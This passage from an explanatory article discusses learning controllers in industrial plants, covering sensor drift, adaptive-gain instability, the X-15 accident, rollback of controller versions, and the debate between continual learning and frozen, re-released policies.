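A site that retrains daily may use about 90 sets of networks in three months. The reported savings are for the whole series, and the last set had almost no operating record when the trial ended. The re-verification requirements in IEC 61508 are meant for systems that change far less often. The Danish gate controller would change even more often than these networks.

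### Slow drift within the limits

Cooling-plant sensors lose accuracy over months, and the learned controller adjusted to the errors. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where a 45°F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it saved energy without breaking the limit.

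But the correct setting now depended on a faulty sensor. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same 47°F setting would have produced 47°F water until the controller adjusted. That could take a while, because each new day adds about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 in a month of data. If the main sensor had instead drifted to read 2°F low, the controller could have let the real supply temperature rise to 47°F without any recorded breach. To find such errors, the researchers compared the two sensors when only one chiller was running, since both should then give the same reading.

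Control engineers knew about a more dangerous kind of drift long before neural networks were common. By the early 1980s, they had proved that some adaptive controllers would remain stable if the engineers' model of the equipment had the right structure. In 1985, Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that when the model left out some of the equipment's fast behaviour, a small persistent disturbance could make the controller's internal settings drift slowly until the system became unstable.

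In a simplified example, a pressure controller multiplies the error by a gain k to decide how strongly to respond. Every five minutes it raises k by 0.01 × error², on the assumption that a lasting error needs a stronger response. Sensor noise alone gives an average squared error of 0.04, so k rises by about 0.12 a day. Starting from 1, it reaches 10 after 78 days. If delays in the pump make the system unstable above 10, the pressure looks normal for 11 weeks and then begins to swing. A limit on pump speed gives no warning, because every command stays within the allowed range.

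Engineers can prevent this by capping k or by pausing adaptation while errors are no larger than the noise. These remedies are harder to apply to a neural network, which has thousands of weights, none with a known safe maximum.

### The X-15 accident

The best-known failure involving an adaptive controller occurred on 15 November 1967, when an X-15, a rocket-powered research plane, went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

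The X-15's adaptive control system adjusted its gains in flight, aiming to keep them as high as possible without causing an oscillation. This helped because the control surfaces' effect varies enormously as the air changes between the ground and the edge of space. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports benefits over 65 flights, but also gains that dropped at the wrong moment and excessive gains that led to growing motions.

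On Adams's flight, the trouble began with an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The plane later entered a spin and came out of it into an upside-down dive. Within seconds, the adaptive system began a sustained oscillation.

Investigators differ on how much the adaptation contributed to the X-15 accident. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the anomalous behaviour with a detailed model of the controller and used what they learned to design one with a stability proof. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also covers electrical and instrument failures, and displays that affected the pilot's decisions. This broader explanation is more convincing for the whole accident, since the plane was already out of control before the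 oscillation in the dive. It also makes the accident weaker evidence against adaptation in general.

The X-15 system changed a few gains within seconds and did not learn a policy over months, but it shows that an adaptive controller can fail just when faulty equipment has put its operator under the most pressure. Engineers kept working on adaptive control, and *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* recounts how the field turned towards methods designed for stability. NASA later reused some of the X-15 concepts for its Space Launch System rocket, where the adaptive part supplements a conventional controller.

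### Going back to an earlier version

When the learned controller had a fault in Luo and colleagues' buildings, control returned to the rule-based system. This fallback is dependable because operators know the rules and retraining never changes them, but the building loses the energy savings until the learned controller is back in use. Restoring the previous week's networks instead might keep most of the savings, but the published design doesn't describe doing this.

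For a rollback to work, the utility would have to save the networks, limits and software versions together. During the trial, the team changed some limits, and engineers several times changed the software that turned the controller's outputs into equipment commands. An old network running with the new software might wrongly predict the effect of its settings. The utility would also have to check the old combination against the plant as it is now, because a technician may have recalibrated a sensor since it was saved.

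The training data can also bring the fault back. Suppose a level sensor sticks on Monday, and by Thursday the controller is behaving badly. Engineers restore Sunday's version, but the next retraining uses all the stored data, including the three days of bad readings. Unless someone removes or corrects those records, the fault may return.

### The case for learning in service

A frozen policy gets worse as the plant changes, and this is the main argument of Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, which also took part in the early research at Drayton Valley. They argue that a controller should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward signal and its surroundings are too complex for it to have found the best policy beforehand. Such surroundings can change in four ways:

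- The controller's own actions change them.
- Outside conditions change, through the seasons or ageing equipment, for example.
- People change the goal.
- Situations arise that training never included.

Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a motor had to swing upright. They increased friction at the joint over 250,000 steps to imitate rust, and saved a frozen copy of the learning controller every 30,000 steps. The frozen copies got worse as friction grew because they hadn't learned to push hard enough. The learning controller stayed close to its best performance. Without the added friction, the later frozen copies did just as well as the learning controller.

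The simulation clearly shows that learning helps when the equipment changes in a way the controller can't observe. But it included no operators. If it had, their overrides could have biased the controller's estimates, because the controller used a form of Sarsa.

The commercial examples also carry less risk than controlling a city's water supply. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updates its code-suggestion model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's learning system for matching drivers with passengers added more than $30 million in yearly revenue. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match may delay a passenger by a few minutes. Both companies also get a lot of feedback quickly, whereas a dosing agent may wait hours to measure the effect of one change.

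Process control has less evidence from real equipment. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that was trained on a simulated chemical reactor and then kept learning on another simulated reactor with about 2.5% less volume. This controller did better than one that started from nothing. The paper concludes that online tuning can be safe, but it describes no override or fallback, and the controller wasn't tested on a physical reactor.

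### The case for freezing and re-releasing

With a frozen policy, engineers know which version they tested, which one is running and which one to restore. They can also detect tampering more easily and give each release a long trial before it takes control, as on Interstate 24.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can test a frozen policy more thoroughly, but argue that it is no safer, because it either degrades or needs people to retrain it. This argument is weaker for equipment that changes slowly. Scale and dirt reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, so releasing an updated policy every few months could keep up with most of the change. A frozen policy needs retraining only when the same measurements call for a different action, or when conditions fall outside those it was trained on.

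Freezing a controller works less well when the plant changes faster than engineers can approve a release. At Drayton Valley, the frozen model's predictions were far off within weeks. This is a good reason to keep learning in service, but the effects of a dose at that plant took hours to appear. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases with a trustworthy reward signal, and they accept that a worn sensor can corrupt it. Many city plants would therefore benefit from controllers that keep learning, but lack a reliable signal to train them on.

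Behdin and colleagues count periodic retraining as a form of continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy for unexpected behaviour. They also advise companies to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned", which is poor advice for a utility that may need to restore an earlier version of its controller at short notice. A utility could let a copy of the controller learn continuously in the background and require a person to approve each version before it controls the pumps. It would lose some performance between releases but would keep a known version to return to.

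No one knows how much performance a controller in any of the city systems would lose if it were frozen. Running a frozen copy and a learning one on alternate days would measure the loss directly, much as Luo and colleagues alternated their controller with the ordinary rules. They decided against comparing versions of their own model because each would have had to run long enough to cover a full range of weather and demand.
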